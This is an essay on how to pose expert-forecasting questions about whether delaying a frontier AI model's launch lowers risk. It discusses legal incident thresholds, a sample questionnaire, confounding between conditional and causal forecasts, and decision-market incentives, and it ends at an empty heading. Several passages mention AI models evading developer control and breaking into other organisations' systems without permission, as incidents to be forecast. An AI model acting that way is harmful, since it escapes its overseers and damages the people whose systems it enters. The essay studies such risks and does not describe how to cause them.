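Suppose a developer has finished a model, M, and plans to launch it on 1 March 2027, but is considering 1 September instead. The organiser first has to define the action and what it replaces. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a law on the most powerful general-purpose or "frontier" models, has a usable definition of a launch, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving it to someone mainly for development or evaluation does not count, so sending M to outside testers in February would not be a launch. Forecasting platforms routinely settle details like this. In Good Judgment Open's *When will North Korea next launch an ICBM* (2023), a missile counts as launched if credible reports say it left the ground, and the question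 relies on data from a named research centre if the missile's range is in doubt.

The delay needs a longer description, covering whether staff go on using M in the meantime, whether they train its successor, and whether the developer announces the delay. It is harder to decide whether to prescribe what the developer does with the extra time. If the organiser specifies that 200 people will spend six months testing M, the panel judges an ideal delay that the developer may not carry out. It is usually better to describe the developer's actual plans and let the panel predict how well they will go. Launching in March is also an action, so its description should include the safeguards M would have on that day.

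Next, the organiser replaces "risk" with an outcome, such as a serious incident. The question should cover every developer's frontier models, because if only incidents involving M count, the experts' answers will leave out harm from a careless rival that takes the lead. "Serious" also needs a threshold, such as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

An early deadline can exaggerate the benefit of a delay. Suppose M has a 2% chance of causing an incident in each year that it is on the market, and the delay does not make it safer. By the end of February 2028, M will have been on the market for twelve months if it launched in March 2027, but only six if it launched in September. The delay appears to halve the risk from 2% to 1%, although it has only postponed it. With a deadline of February 2030, the risks are about 5.9% and 4.9%, and the apparent reduction shrinks to 16%. Counting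 twelve months from each launch date removes this effect, but it compares different periods, in which rivals and defenders will have different tools. The best compromise is probably to use the same late deadline for both options, and to add an earlier one if the developer wants to know what happens during the delay itself.

Finally, the question needs resolution criteria, which say who will decide the answer, from what evidence and when. The repaired version might read:

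> What is the probability that, between 1 March 2027 and 28 February 2030, a single incident to which a frontier AI model materially contributed kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage? Answer once for a launch on 1 March 2027 and once for a launch on 1 September 2027, as described on the first page. On 31 August 2030, the three judges named there will decide by majority whether such an incident occurred, using court records, government reports and developers' published reports.

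This is much longer than the original, but two panellists who give different answers to it probably disagree about AI.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether a question is clear enough using what Howard (1988), in *Decision Analysis*, called the clarity test. They imagine a clairvoyant who knows every fact, including future newspaper reports and instrument readings, but has no judgement of her own. The question passes if she can answer it without asking what it means.

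"Would delaying the launch reduce risk?" fails the test because the clairvoyant would have to ask how long a delay, what kind of risk and for whom. With the repaired question, she can count the dead and add up the damage, but she can't tell whether a model "materially contributed", because that takes judgement. The organiser can add a rule, such as that the incident would probably have stayed below the threshold without the model, but somebody still has to apply it. The question therefore names judges, whose verdict the clairvoyant can foresee even though she couldn't reach it herself.

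The clairvoyant also sees only the future that will happen. If the developer launches in March, she knows what follows, but not what would have followed a September launch. Passing the test therefore shows that the outcome is clearly defined, but not that the wording isolates the delay's own effect. To test whether the action is clearly defined, decision analysts imagine a wizard who can change the future if he gets a well-defined request. "Delay M" is not well defined enough, because he would have to ask whether to lock out the staff as well.

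People can misread a question even if it passes the test. In *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalls a forecasting tournament that asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong political views instead answered whether Israel had killed him. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did find evidence of it. A panellist who dislikes the AI industry could make the same mistake with a question about a launch delay, and answer whether the developer deserves trust.

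*Review of SEE guidelines*, a survey of guidance on structured expert elicitation, lists neutral wording as a principle for writing questions. "Would rushing M to market endanger the public?" is slightly clearer than the original question, but it is worse because "rushing" and "endanger" are loaded words.

### Incident thresholds in the law

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion come from American laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in property damage. New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws count deaths and serious injuries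 together, so a question about "50 deaths" covers a rarer event than the laws do.

The thresholds in these laws are a political choice. An earlier analysis by a California Assembly committee gives SB 53's threshold as more than 100 people, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives New York's as 100 or more. By the following April, the firm's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported that New York's had been amended to more than 50. That amendment would have changed a panel's probabilities even though the danger was the same.

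The main reason to use the legal figures anyway is that a panel can then compare its estimates more easily with other work that uses them. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, told the Harvard Gazette in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* that he and his co-authors took the same thresholds from frontier AI laws for their paper on AI-enabled terrorism.

Copying the whole definition would be a mistake, however. It defines a risk, and the clairvoyant can't look up whether a risk was "foreseeable and material". SB 53 also covers only some kinds of conduct:

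- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or the equivalent of murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of the developer or user.

This list seems to exclude cyberattacks that criminals direct at every step with a model's help, though these are one of the more obvious ways to misuse a model that is good at hacking. The law also excludes harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in substantially similar form. An organiser who cares about these cases should keep the law's numbers and drop its other conditions. The organiser also has to define "serious injury", which the law's list of definitions omits. One option is to count any injury that puts someone in hospital overnight.

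SB 53 is less helpful as a source of answers. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, but these reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information, which might show that an incident happened but not whose model was involved. Newspapers would presumably cover an incident with more than 50 victims, but might never hear of a smaller one.

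The threshold is also so high that panellists may give very small probabilities, which people find hard to tell apart. As far as anyone has reported, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 fell far short of it. It therefore makes sense to also ask about a lower threshold. SB 53's list of critical safety incidents includes a loss of control that causes any death or bodily injury, and the organiser could set a still lower threshold by asking about confirmed break-ins by AI models. Such questions will resolve sooner and more often, but the results are evidence about catastrophes only if the same weaknesses cause both the smaller incidents and the catastrophes.

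### Indicators of falling safety standards

"Falling safety standards" was part of what OpenAI meant by acceleration risk, but it has no natural measure. A panel needs indicators, and each one can move without the risk moving:

| Indicator | What would settle the answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Days between outside testers' first access and launch | The developer's safety report, or the testers | Automated tests may do in a week what used to take a month |
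| Publication of a safety report | The developer's website | A long report can describe poor tests |
| Changes to the developer's safety framework | The old and new versions | A stricter text can go with laxer practice |
| Spending on computing | Annual accounts | More computing can also serve safety research |

The risk can also rise while the first indicator stays the same, for example if rivals keep testing for 60 days but their models become much more dangerous.

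A law can make an indicator useless by requiring the behavior it measures. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they launch a new model, including how far outside evaluators were involved. For a rival that has to comply, "Will it publish a safety report?" is now almost certain to resolve as yes, with or without a delay. It is more useful to ask how long the evaluators had access. The law also makes changes to frameworks easier to follow, because developers must publish any material change within 30 days and justify it, but someone still has to judge whether the change weakened the framework.

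Tetlock describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that can be settled beyond dispute tend to be about small things, while policymakers care about large, vague ones. He suggests asking a cluster of small questions that each help a little to answer the big one. When he presented the idea, the political scientist Margaret Levi objected that the small events might not add up to anything. Several clashes at sea might each have a local cause and reveal nothing about China's wider intentions. Tetlock agreed that they don't necessarily add up, but said they shift the debate one way or the other.

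How much an indicator should change an expert's estimate depends on how much more likely it is if standards are falling than if they aren't. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 40% chance that rivals' standards are falling. She puts the probability of shorter testing at 60% if they are and 30% if they aren't. Seeing shorter testing then doubles her odds, which raises her estimate from 40% to 57%. A second, independent indicator of the same strength would raise it to 73%. But if a rival shortened its testing and weakened its framework in a single decision, the second indicator adds little. Levi's objection is strongest in cases like this, where an organiser could easily count one event as two.

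Experts can also be asked to predict the verdict of a later panel. In Tetlock's example, forecasters would predict whether a panel of Russia specialists will conclude at the end of 2016 that Russia has become more aggressive. The panel's conclusion could be checked, even though "aggressive" has no agreed definition. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, similarly propose testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgments on matters that nobody can score directly, such as how much a measure would lower a risk. For a launch delay, the organiser could promise to ask 15 named safety researchers in January 2029 whether leading developers test less thoroughly than in 2027, and have the experts predict their answers. This question captures more of what "standards" means than a count of days does, but the researchers may know little about what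 happens inside the companies.

### Making "acceleration" precise

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, faced the same difficulty with faster AI progress. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, reported a pilot survey of 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They wanted to know whether AI that can do AI research would more than triple the pace of AI progress.

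To make this precise, they asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, "effective compute" would grow by at least the same factor as it did from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Effective compute combines larger computers and better algorithms in one number. It measures how many times the older model's computing power a team would have needed to match a newer model with the older algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. If the newer model used twice the computing power and its algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance, effective compute grew fourfold.

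"Three times as fast" here means that six years' growth in effective compute happens in two, which is a bigger change than the phrase may suggest. Suppose, as an invented figure, that effective compute had grown fourfold a year. It would grow 4,096-fold in six years, and to grow that much in two, it would have to increase 64-fold a year. A panellist who simply tripled the annual factor would imagine a twelvefold increase each year instead, and would be answering a question about a much likelier event.

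The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR and FRI then asked how the participants' estimates would change if tests showed AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%. METR concluded that this result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. Almost all of the change would come from the superforecasters. Scores above human level on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would not have been very informative to either group, because many participants already expected them by 2027.

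The pilot also asked about effects on society, and METR and FRI again had to find proxies for them. They chose large, unmistakable ones, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a higher risk of disasters on the scale of COVID. The experts gave median probabilities above 18% for all four extreme events in the survey, while the superforecasters gave medians below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but a gap remained between them.

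METR calls the results only suggestive. The sample was small and did not represent AI experts in general. Some of the medians are fragile because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Some participants also seemed to understand the concepts differently, despite careful definitions. Experts generally assumed that a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while superforecasters were split on this. The participants' written reasons showed that people can interpret even a well-defined condition differently.

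The definition also has a gap, because METR leaves it to a theoretical panel of experts to decide, based on economic value, when two very different models perform equally well. The clairvoyant can't foresee the verdict of a panel that never meets, so an organiser who wants to resolve the question would have to convene one.

METR's question is a good model of precision but is probably too coarse for a launch delay. One developer's six-month delay might change the probability of such an enormous acceleration by a fraction of a percentage point, and few panellists could estimate that. The date on which a rival catches up with M is more sensitive and could easily move by weeks or months.

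### Choosing between candidate questions

An organiser can think of far more questions than a panel can answer. *Conditional Trees*, a 2024 FRI study by McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, presents a way to rank questions by how much their answers would change a forecast. The ranking starts from an "ultimate question", *U*, that the organiser cares about but can't resolve soon. A candidate question, *c*, is useful if either answer is reasonably likely and learning the answer would change the forecaster's estimate of *U* a good deal.

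The measure is called value of information (VOI):

VOI = *P*(*c*) × *D*[*P*(*U* | *c*), *P*(*U*)] + *P*(not *c*) × *D*[*P*(*U* | not *c*), *P*(*U*)]

Here *P*(*U* | *c*) is the forecaster's probability of *U* if the answer to *c* is yes. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. For yes-or-no questions, *D*[*q*, *p*] = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)). The maximum VOI is what the forecaster would gain by learning the answer to *U* itself, which is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is *P*(*U*). Dividing VOI by this maximum gives a percentage that can be compared between people who start from very different probabilities.

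Suppose a panellist puts the probability of a serious incident by 2030 at 10%. The organiser is choosing between two shorter-term questions, and the panellist gives these invented answers:

| | Does a rival match M by September? | Do thieves steal M by September? |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of yes | 50% | 1% |
| Probability of an incident if yes | 15% | 60% |
| Probability of an incident if no | 5% | 9.5% |
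| VOI | 0.0145 | 0.0076 |
| Percentage of maximum | 4.5% | 2.4% |

The question about the rival is almost twice as informative as the question about a theft because the panellist is nearly certain that no theft will happen, although one would be far more alarming.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 3 superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk about whether AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100. Interviewees proposed earlier events that they thought at least 10% likely and that would greatly change their forecast, and the researchers turned these into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their own forecast.

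The researchers compared a subset of these questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions that resolve by 2030, theirs were nine times as informative on average. Their best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question. Even the best question therefore resolved only a small part of the forecasters' uncertainty. FRI has since published its four most informative questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus, together with forecasts of extinction that depend on their answers (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024).

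The evidence for the method is promising but thin. The panel had only eight people, who made snap judgements of no more than a minute per question. They also predicted how they would change their minds, and they may not change them that way when the time comes. The method took a lot of work, with more than 20 interviews and 75 questions to write. Interviewers found that experts tended to propose dramatic, unlikely events over duller, more likely ones, which is the mistake in the example above.

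Different panellists also find different questions informative. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, another FRI study, forecasters worried about AI cared most about questions on alignment, while sceptics preferred questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Two often-discussed topics, near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, did not seem to matter much to either group. An organiser who lets only one camp choose the questions will probably leave out the other camp's main uncertainties.

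The formula also needs an adjustment for launch delays. It favours questions whose answers would change the estimated risk, but the developer wants to know how the risk differs between two launch dates. For example, news that a hostile government has built a powerful model might raise the risk by five points regardless of when M launches. A question about this would score well on VOI but wouldn't help the developer decide whether to delay. The organiser should therefore also ask how each answer would change the estimated effect of the delay, and prefer questions whose answers would change it a lot.

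### A questionnaire

The first page describes the two options, so the questions don't have to repeat them. Under option A, the developer makes M available to all paying customers on 1 March 2027, with the safeguards in its launch plan. Under option B, it announces a delay on 1 March and releases M in the same way on 1 September. Until then, only staff and outside evaluators use M, and work on the next model continues as planned.

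Panellists answer each question for both options unless otherwise stated, giving a best estimate and a range. They then estimate the difference between the options directly. They can also tick "outside my expertise". The experts on flame retardants wanted such a box, because the closest choice they had was "very low confidence". The questions are unusually detailed, and the Delphi study of 272 experts on AI risks used much vaguer scenarios. Square brackets mark details for the organiser to fill in.

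The opening group covers competitive outcomes:

1. On what date will another developer first launch a model that scores at least as high on [index and version] as M scored on 1 March 2027?
2. For the first flagship model that [rival] launches after 1 March 2027, how many days before the launch will outside evaluators have had access?
3. Will [rival]'s safety report for that model include the results of tests for biological, chemical and hacking abilities, and name an outside evaluator?
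4. By 31 December 2028, will any of [three rivals] change its safety framework in a way that at least two of [three judges] consider weaker overall?
5. How much capital expenditure will [rival] report for 2028?

The index needs a fixed version because its maintainers may revise the scores, and a substitute in case they stop publishing it. For the second question, the organiser can ask the evaluators for the number of days if the report doesn't give it, and cancels the question if they won't say.

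Safety outcomes come next. Question 6 is the repaired question, with its threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion. The others ask about smaller incidents and where they start:

7. Between 1 March 2027 and 28 February 2028, how many times will a developer or government confirm that a frontier model broke into another organisation's systems without permission from that organisation?
8. What is the probability that M causes such a break-in while only staff and evaluators have access to it?

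Question 8 is there because a delay extends the period of internal use. A panel that considered only M's customers would overlook this. Question 7 has an early deadline, so it mainly measures what happens during the delay and shortly afterwards.

The third group is about how rivals respond to the delay:

9. Under option B, what is the probability that at least one of [three rivals] announces a delay of its own by 1 June 2027 and cites safety as a reason?
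10. On what date will [rival] launch its next flagship model?
11. On 1 September 2027, which developer's launched model will have the highest score on [index and version]?

The experts are asked for a rival's launch date under both options, which shows whether the rival would launch earlier under one of them. Asking whether it will "bring its launch forward" would require knowing the date it had planned, and outsiders rarely do. The probabilities for question 11 have to add up to 100% across the developers. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends this kind of consistency, as well as asking about one quantity conditionally on another when the two are likely to be correlated. For example, if the panel thinks a new leader would test less, question 2 needs separate answers for the cases where the lead changes and where it doesn't.

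The fourth group asks how the developer will use the time:

12. Under option B, what is the probability that testers find a defect in M by 1 September that they rate as [severity level] and that was not on the developer's list on 1 March?
13. If they do, what is the probability that the developer fixes it before the launch, so that an independent team can't reproduce it in two weeks of trying?
14. If the developer launches in March instead, what is the probability that it finds and fixes the same defect before the defect causes serious harm?

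The last question is easy to forget. Suppose the answers are 40%, 50% and 70%. The chance that the delay leads to a successful repair is 40% × 50%, or 20%. But if the developer would have made the repair in time after a March launch in 70% of those cases, the delay is decisive in only 30% of them, or 6% overall. This calculation assumes that the defects the developer can fix before September are no easier to fix after a March launch than the others.

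In the fifth group, panellists answer questions 1 and 6 again for delays of one, three and twelve months. The effect may not grow steadily with the length of the delay. Testers may find the worst defects in the first month, while a rival may not overtake the developer until the tenth, so a panellist could reasonably say that three months would lower the risk and twelve would raise it. If the organiser asks only about six months, the developer can't tell whether a shorter delay would achieve most of the benefit. Panellists should see their answers for all four delays side by side, because many will want to correct them once they see the pattern.

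The sixth group compares the delay with other mitigations, again using questions 1 and 6:

- a quieter launch on 1 March, without an event, advertising or published comparisons with rivals
- staged access, with M available to at most 200 vetted organisations from 1 March and to everyone from 1 September
- a full launch on 1 March with stronger safeguards, such as identity checks for anyone who wants help with computer security

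A delay could be better than an immediate launch but still worse than staged access. The organiser should also ask about promising combinations, such as a later launch with less publicity.

Repeating only two questions for each option keeps the workload bearable. Asking all fourteen about an immediate launch, four delays and three alternatives would require 112 estimates, not counting ranges or combinations, and few experts would answer that many carefully. If even the shorter version is too long, the organiser can use the VOI ranking to drop questions, or give the first and third groups of questions to people who know the industry and the fourth to people who know how to test models.

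The final group asks for reasons, and for what would change the panellist's mind:

- By what steps does the delay change your answer to question 6, and which step are you least sure of?
- What event before 1 September 2027, with a probability of at least 10%, would most change your view of the delay's effect?
- How likely is that event, and what would your answers to question 6 be if it happened and if it didn't?

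Organisers should ask panellists for the probability of the event. McCaslin and colleagues left this question out of their interviews and regretted it. The answer lets organisers check a panellist's estimates for consistency, because her overall estimate has to be the average of her estimates with and without the event, weighted by the event's probability. If she puts the overall risk of an incident at 6% and thinks an event with a probability of 20% would raise it to 15%, her estimate without the event has to be 3.75%. If she says 6% both overall and without the event, she has made a mistake and will usually want to revise one of the numbers.

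These answers can also help after the developer has decided to wait. If several panellists say the delay would backfire once a rival launches an equally capable model, the developer can watch for such a launch and call the panel back if one happens in May.

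## Why the risk given a delay is not the effect of the delay

Developers mostly delay a model when its tests look bad. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because the model had not met the company's safety bar. A panellist who reads "if the developer delays M until September" may therefore assume that the tests found something alarming, and raise her estimate of the risk. She has treated the delay as evidence about M, but the developer wanted to know how the delay would change M's risk. A delay can lower the risk even if learning about it raises her estimate.

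### A delay that seems to double the risk

Statisticians write the probability of harm given that the developer delays as *P*(harm | delay). This probability applies to the models that the developer chooses to delay for its usual reasons. *P*(harm | do(delay)) is the probability of harm if someone imposes the delay from outside, regardless of what the tests showed. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* describes such an intervention as interrupting the normal course of affairs, so that a new mechanism replaces the usual causes. An imposed delay gives no evidence about the model, but it still has all the consequences of a delay, such as extra testing and the reactions of rivals.

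Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of models are dangerous. The developer delays 70% of the dangerous models and 10% of the others. A dangerous model has a 20% risk of causing an incident if it launches on time and a 10% risk if it launches late. For the other models, the risks are 2% and 1%. A delay therefore halves the risk of every model. Over 1,000 models, an observer would expect to see this:

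| | Dangerous models | Other models | All models | Incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed | 140 (14 incidents) | 80 (0.8 incidents) | 220 (14.8 incidents) | 6.7% |
| Launched on time | 60 (12 incidents) | 720 (14.4 incidents) | 780 (26.4 incidents) | 3.4% |

The delayed models cause incidents at twice the rate of the others because nearly two-thirds of them are dangerous, compared with one in thirteen of those launched on time. Suppose a regulator sets the launch date instead. If it delays all 1,000 models, the 200 dangerous ones cause 20 incidents and the rest cause 8, a rate of 2.8%. If it makes the developer launch them all on time, the dangerous ones cause 40 incidents and the rest cause 16, a rate of 5.6%.

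Both pairs of figures are correct. An insurer who knows only that a launch was delayed should put the risk of an incident at 6.7%. But a developer that used the conditional forecasts to decide whether to delay would stop delaying its models, and its overall incident rate would rise from 4.1% to 5.6%.

Dangerousness is a confounder here because it influences both the decision to delay and the outcome. Other confounders can make a delay look better than it is. Careful developers may delay more often and also have better security, so their delayed models would cause fewer incidents even if the delays had no effect. Dynomight's *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* gives a medical example. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself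 lowers the risk only slightly, if at all.

### Wording the question so that a delay is not news

The most direct remedy is to tell the experts the test results and ask them to hold those results fixed in both answers. If they know that M is dangerous, they learn nothing more about that from a delay, and in the example they would answer 20% without a delay and 10% with one. These answers are also more useful to the developer, because a delay removes 10 percentage points of risk from a dangerous model and only 1 from any other, while the average over all models is 2.8.

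This works only if the experts know everything relevant that the developer knows. Suppose that 60% of the models with bad test results are dangerous, and that the developer's staff have other suspicions that they don't share. The staff delay 90% of the dangerous models in this group and 50% of the others. Experts who know the test results but not the suspicions would forecast a risk of 7.6% with a delay and 6.2% without one, even though an imposed delay would halve the risk, from 12.8% to 6.4%. Part of this problem is likely to remain, because a developer may have good reasons to keep some results secret, such as those that show how to make a weapon.

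The organiser also has to tell the experts which test results to hold fixed. These should be the results the developer has when it decides whether to delay. If the experts also hold fixed what testers would find between March and September, their estimates will leave out much of the benefit that the delay is supposed to bring.

An imagined coin toss deals with the information that the experts lack. For the model M from the questionnaire, the question might read:

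> Testing of M ends on 26 February 2027, with the results given on the first page. The developer then tosses a fair coin and launches M on 1 March if it lands heads or on 1 September if it lands tails. Nobody outside the company learns about the toss, and the developer explains the date to the public as described on the first page. What is the probability of a serious incident if the coin lands heads, and what is it if the coin lands tails?

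The result of a coin toss doesn't depend on the staff's suspicions, so a panellist has no reason to think worse of M when the coin lands tails. The toss has to come after testing ends, since otherwise the date could influence which tests the developer runs. It also has to be secret, because rivals who heard that a coin had caused the delay would learn nothing about M and would hardly see an example of responsible behaviour. The panel would then be judging a different delay from the one the developer is considering. The main weakness is that the toss is imaginary. Some panellists will find it silly and answer the question they had expected, and others may wonder whether a company that launches models by coin toss has a competent safety team.

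An easier remedy, already in the questionnaire, is to ask the same person about both launch dates. If half the panel answered for March and the other half for September, the difference could come from who was in each half. A panellist who sees both questions can also notice that she has assumed a different model in each answer. But she may not, and 6.7% and 3.4% are consistent answers to a conditional question. The organiser can check by asking how likely M is to be dangerous in each case. If she says 64% with a delay and 8% without one, she has treated the delay as evidence that M is dangerous.

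The organiser can also ask about the confounder separately and do the adjustment for the panel. If *z* stands for the possible states of the confounder, the adjustment formula is:

*P*(harm | do(delay)) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> *P*(harm | delay, *z*) × *P*(*z*)

Each panellist estimates the risk for a delayed model that is dangerous and for one that is not, and the organiser weights these estimates by how common each kind is among all models. In the example, that gives 10% × 0.2 + 1% × 0.8 = 2.8%. The conditional forecast uses the same estimates but weights them by *P*(*z* | delay), the share of each kind among delayed models, which gives 10% × 0.636 + 1% × 0.364 = 6.7%.

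The formula gives the right answer only if *z* includes every important confounder. Dangerousness, the developer's carefulness and pressure from a rival, each with two levels, make eight combinations. A panellist would have to estimate sixteen risks, one with a delay and one without for each combination, and also how likely each combination is. Few people could do that well. It probably makes more sense to adjust for dangerousness alone and use the coin toss to deal with the other confounders. The organiser must also adjust only for things the delay can't change. M's safeguards in September are not a confounder, because improving them is one purpose of waiting.

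### Whether people notice the difference

Some experimental evidence suggests that people can tell the two kinds of question apart. In four experiments in *Seeing Versus Doing* (Waldmann and Hagmayer, 2005), people first learned only by observation how events were related. Their later predictions differed depending on whether they believed an event had merely occurred or someone had brought it about. The predictions also reflected which event caused which, and how strongly. Four further experiments, in Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions*, supported the view that people treat their own choices as interventions.

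These results are encouraging, but they come from learning and choice tasks. A panellist asked about a launch delay is predicting what follows from a company's choice rather than making the choice herself, so it is natural for her to ask why the company made it. In ordinary English, "if the developer delays M" can introduce a question about either the risk given a delay or the effect of the delay. An organiser could measure how much the wording matters by randomly giving half the panel the plain question and the other half the coin-toss version. A large gap between the halves would suggest that many panellists treated the delay in the plain question as evidence about the company's situation.

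Without the wording of OpenAI's questions, outsiders can't tell which probability the GPT-4 forecasters estimated. A forecaster who took a further six-month delay as a sign of trouble with GPT-4 might have expected rivals to feel less hurried for that reason alone. Her forecast would then have exaggerated how much OpenAI could reduce acceleration by choosing to wait.

### The same trap in decision markets

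Economists and bloggers have argued about this problem mainly in connection with decision markets, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1996. *My Best Idea* (Hanson, 2026) defines them as speculative markets that advise on a decision by estimating outcomes conditional on it. Hanson calls their use in government "futarchy". A developer could open two markets in contracts that pay $1 if a serious incident happens by 2030. Bets in the first would count only if M launches in March, and bets in the second only if it launches in September. Traders in the market whose condition fails would get their money back. If traders knew only the general figures in the worked example, the March contract would sell for about 3.4 cents and the September contract for about 6.7 cents, and a naive reader would conclude that waiting is dangerous.

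Dynomight made this objection in 2022 in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, and more forcefully in June 2025 in the post with the vitamin D example. Suppose traders think Tesla would do slightly better under a new chief executive than under Elon Musk, but have also heard a rumour that the chair of the board wants to ruin him. If she fires him, the rumour is probably true, and she may go on to damage the company. Traders could therefore expect a lower share price if he is fired than if he stays, even though firing him would help.

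Dynomight argues that the problem remains even if the developer promises to follow the prices, so that its private reasons no longer matter. The argument uses two coins, each with a contract that pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is always heads. The organiser flips whichever coin has the more expensive contract and cancels bets on the other. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader should pay more for B's contract. If other traders discover that B is always heads, its price rises, the coin is flipped and she wins. If they discover that it is always tails, its price falls and she gets a refund.

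Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, tried this with real traders. He announced that he would reveal the truth about coin B 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article in the site's newsletter, the price of B quickly went to about 90%.

Dynomight also offers a proof that no change to the payouts can fix this while bets are cancelled below some price. A cancelled bet returns the stake regardless of what would have happened. Two traders who agree about what happens when the bet stands will therefore pay the same price, even if they disagree about what happens when it is cancelled. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, but thinks decision-makers should treat them as sceptically as any other observational statistics.

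Hanson has known about the problem since the 1990s and considers it manageable. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he accepts that the coin prices are badly biased, but traces the bias to traders setting a price before new information arrives and someone then using that information to decide. His advice is "Don't do that." In *Decision Selection Bias*, he recommends letting people with inside information trade and announcing clearly when the decision is about to happen. If the prices already reflect everything that will influence the decision, the decision reveals nothing new, just as it would reveal nothing new to a panel that had all the test results.

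The bias is harder to avoid when nobody knows the date of the decision. Hanson discusses a version of the coin game in which, on any given day, the market is as likely to close as the organiser is to reveal the truth about coin B. A trader who expects to break even would pay about 74 cents for B, which is worth only 59 cents, and the price can stay there until the market closes. Hanson's solution is to hold a new market just before each possible decision, with waiting as one of the options. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were decisions of this kind because they had no fixed end. A developer in that position could give its panel the latest results every month, then ask whether to launch now or wait another month.

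The Manifold article also takes Hanson's side, but on different grounds: it calls the coin experiment artificial. Among other things, the traders knew the exact odds, and somebody had promised to reveal the decisive fact just before the end. In another experiment on the site, traders used market prices to choose their moves in a best-of-seven game of rock, paper, scissors and won 4–3. The author rightly doesn't consider that a meaningful test. A player who picks at random would win such a match half the time.

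The charge of artificiality is also weak for a launch delay, because developers do run important tests shortly before a launch and decide whether to delay when they see the results. If the panel answers in January and the tests finish in February, the developer decides using results the panel didn't have, which is the situation Hanson warns against.

A commenter on Dynomight's post makes a better defence. Traders can safely overbid for an option only while it is unlikely to be chosen unless new information arrives, because they would lose money on a bad bet if it were chosen. The highest-priced option could therefore still be the best one, even if the prices are wrong. That would be enough for someone who only wants to pick a chief executive, but a developer also needs to know how large the effect is.

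### Experts who gain by misleading the developer

The traders so far were honest, but experts paid for accuracy can have a reason to lie, because nobody can score a forecast about the option that the developer rejects. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) credits Othman and Sandholm with formalising this problem in 2010.

Suppose a market predicts a 4% risk for a launch now and a 3% risk for a launch after a delay, and the developer will choose the option with the lower forecast. Each expert earns money for improving the previous forecast. The last expert agrees with the 3% but has good evidence that launching now carries an 8% risk. If she says so, the developer delays, nobody scores her correction and she earns nothing. If she also falsely claims that a delay carries a 10% risk, the developer takes the riskier option and launches now, and she can expect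 to be paid for correcting 4% to 8%.

A flat fee removes this motive, but it also removes the reward for effort. Chen and colleagues keep the reward by leaving the decision partly to chance. The developer usually follows the forecasts but gives every option some probability of being chosen, and the organiser divides each score by the probability of the option taken. If the developer delays with a probability of 95% and launches with a probability of 5%, scores for the launch forecast are multiplied by twenty. This offsets the 5% chance that they count, so the expert expects the same reward for correcting the forecast as if the launch were certain, and she can no longer gain by changing the decision.

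They also prove that this randomness is unavoidable. In a market of this kind, every option must have some chance of being chosen, or honesty will not always be the uniquely best strategy for an expert making a single forecast. The smaller that chance, the larger the payments the organiser may have to make. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show how to run such a scheme by trading contracts instead of scoring forecasts, with the same expected payoff. This makes the scheme easier to use but does not remove the randomness.

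### Tossing a real coin

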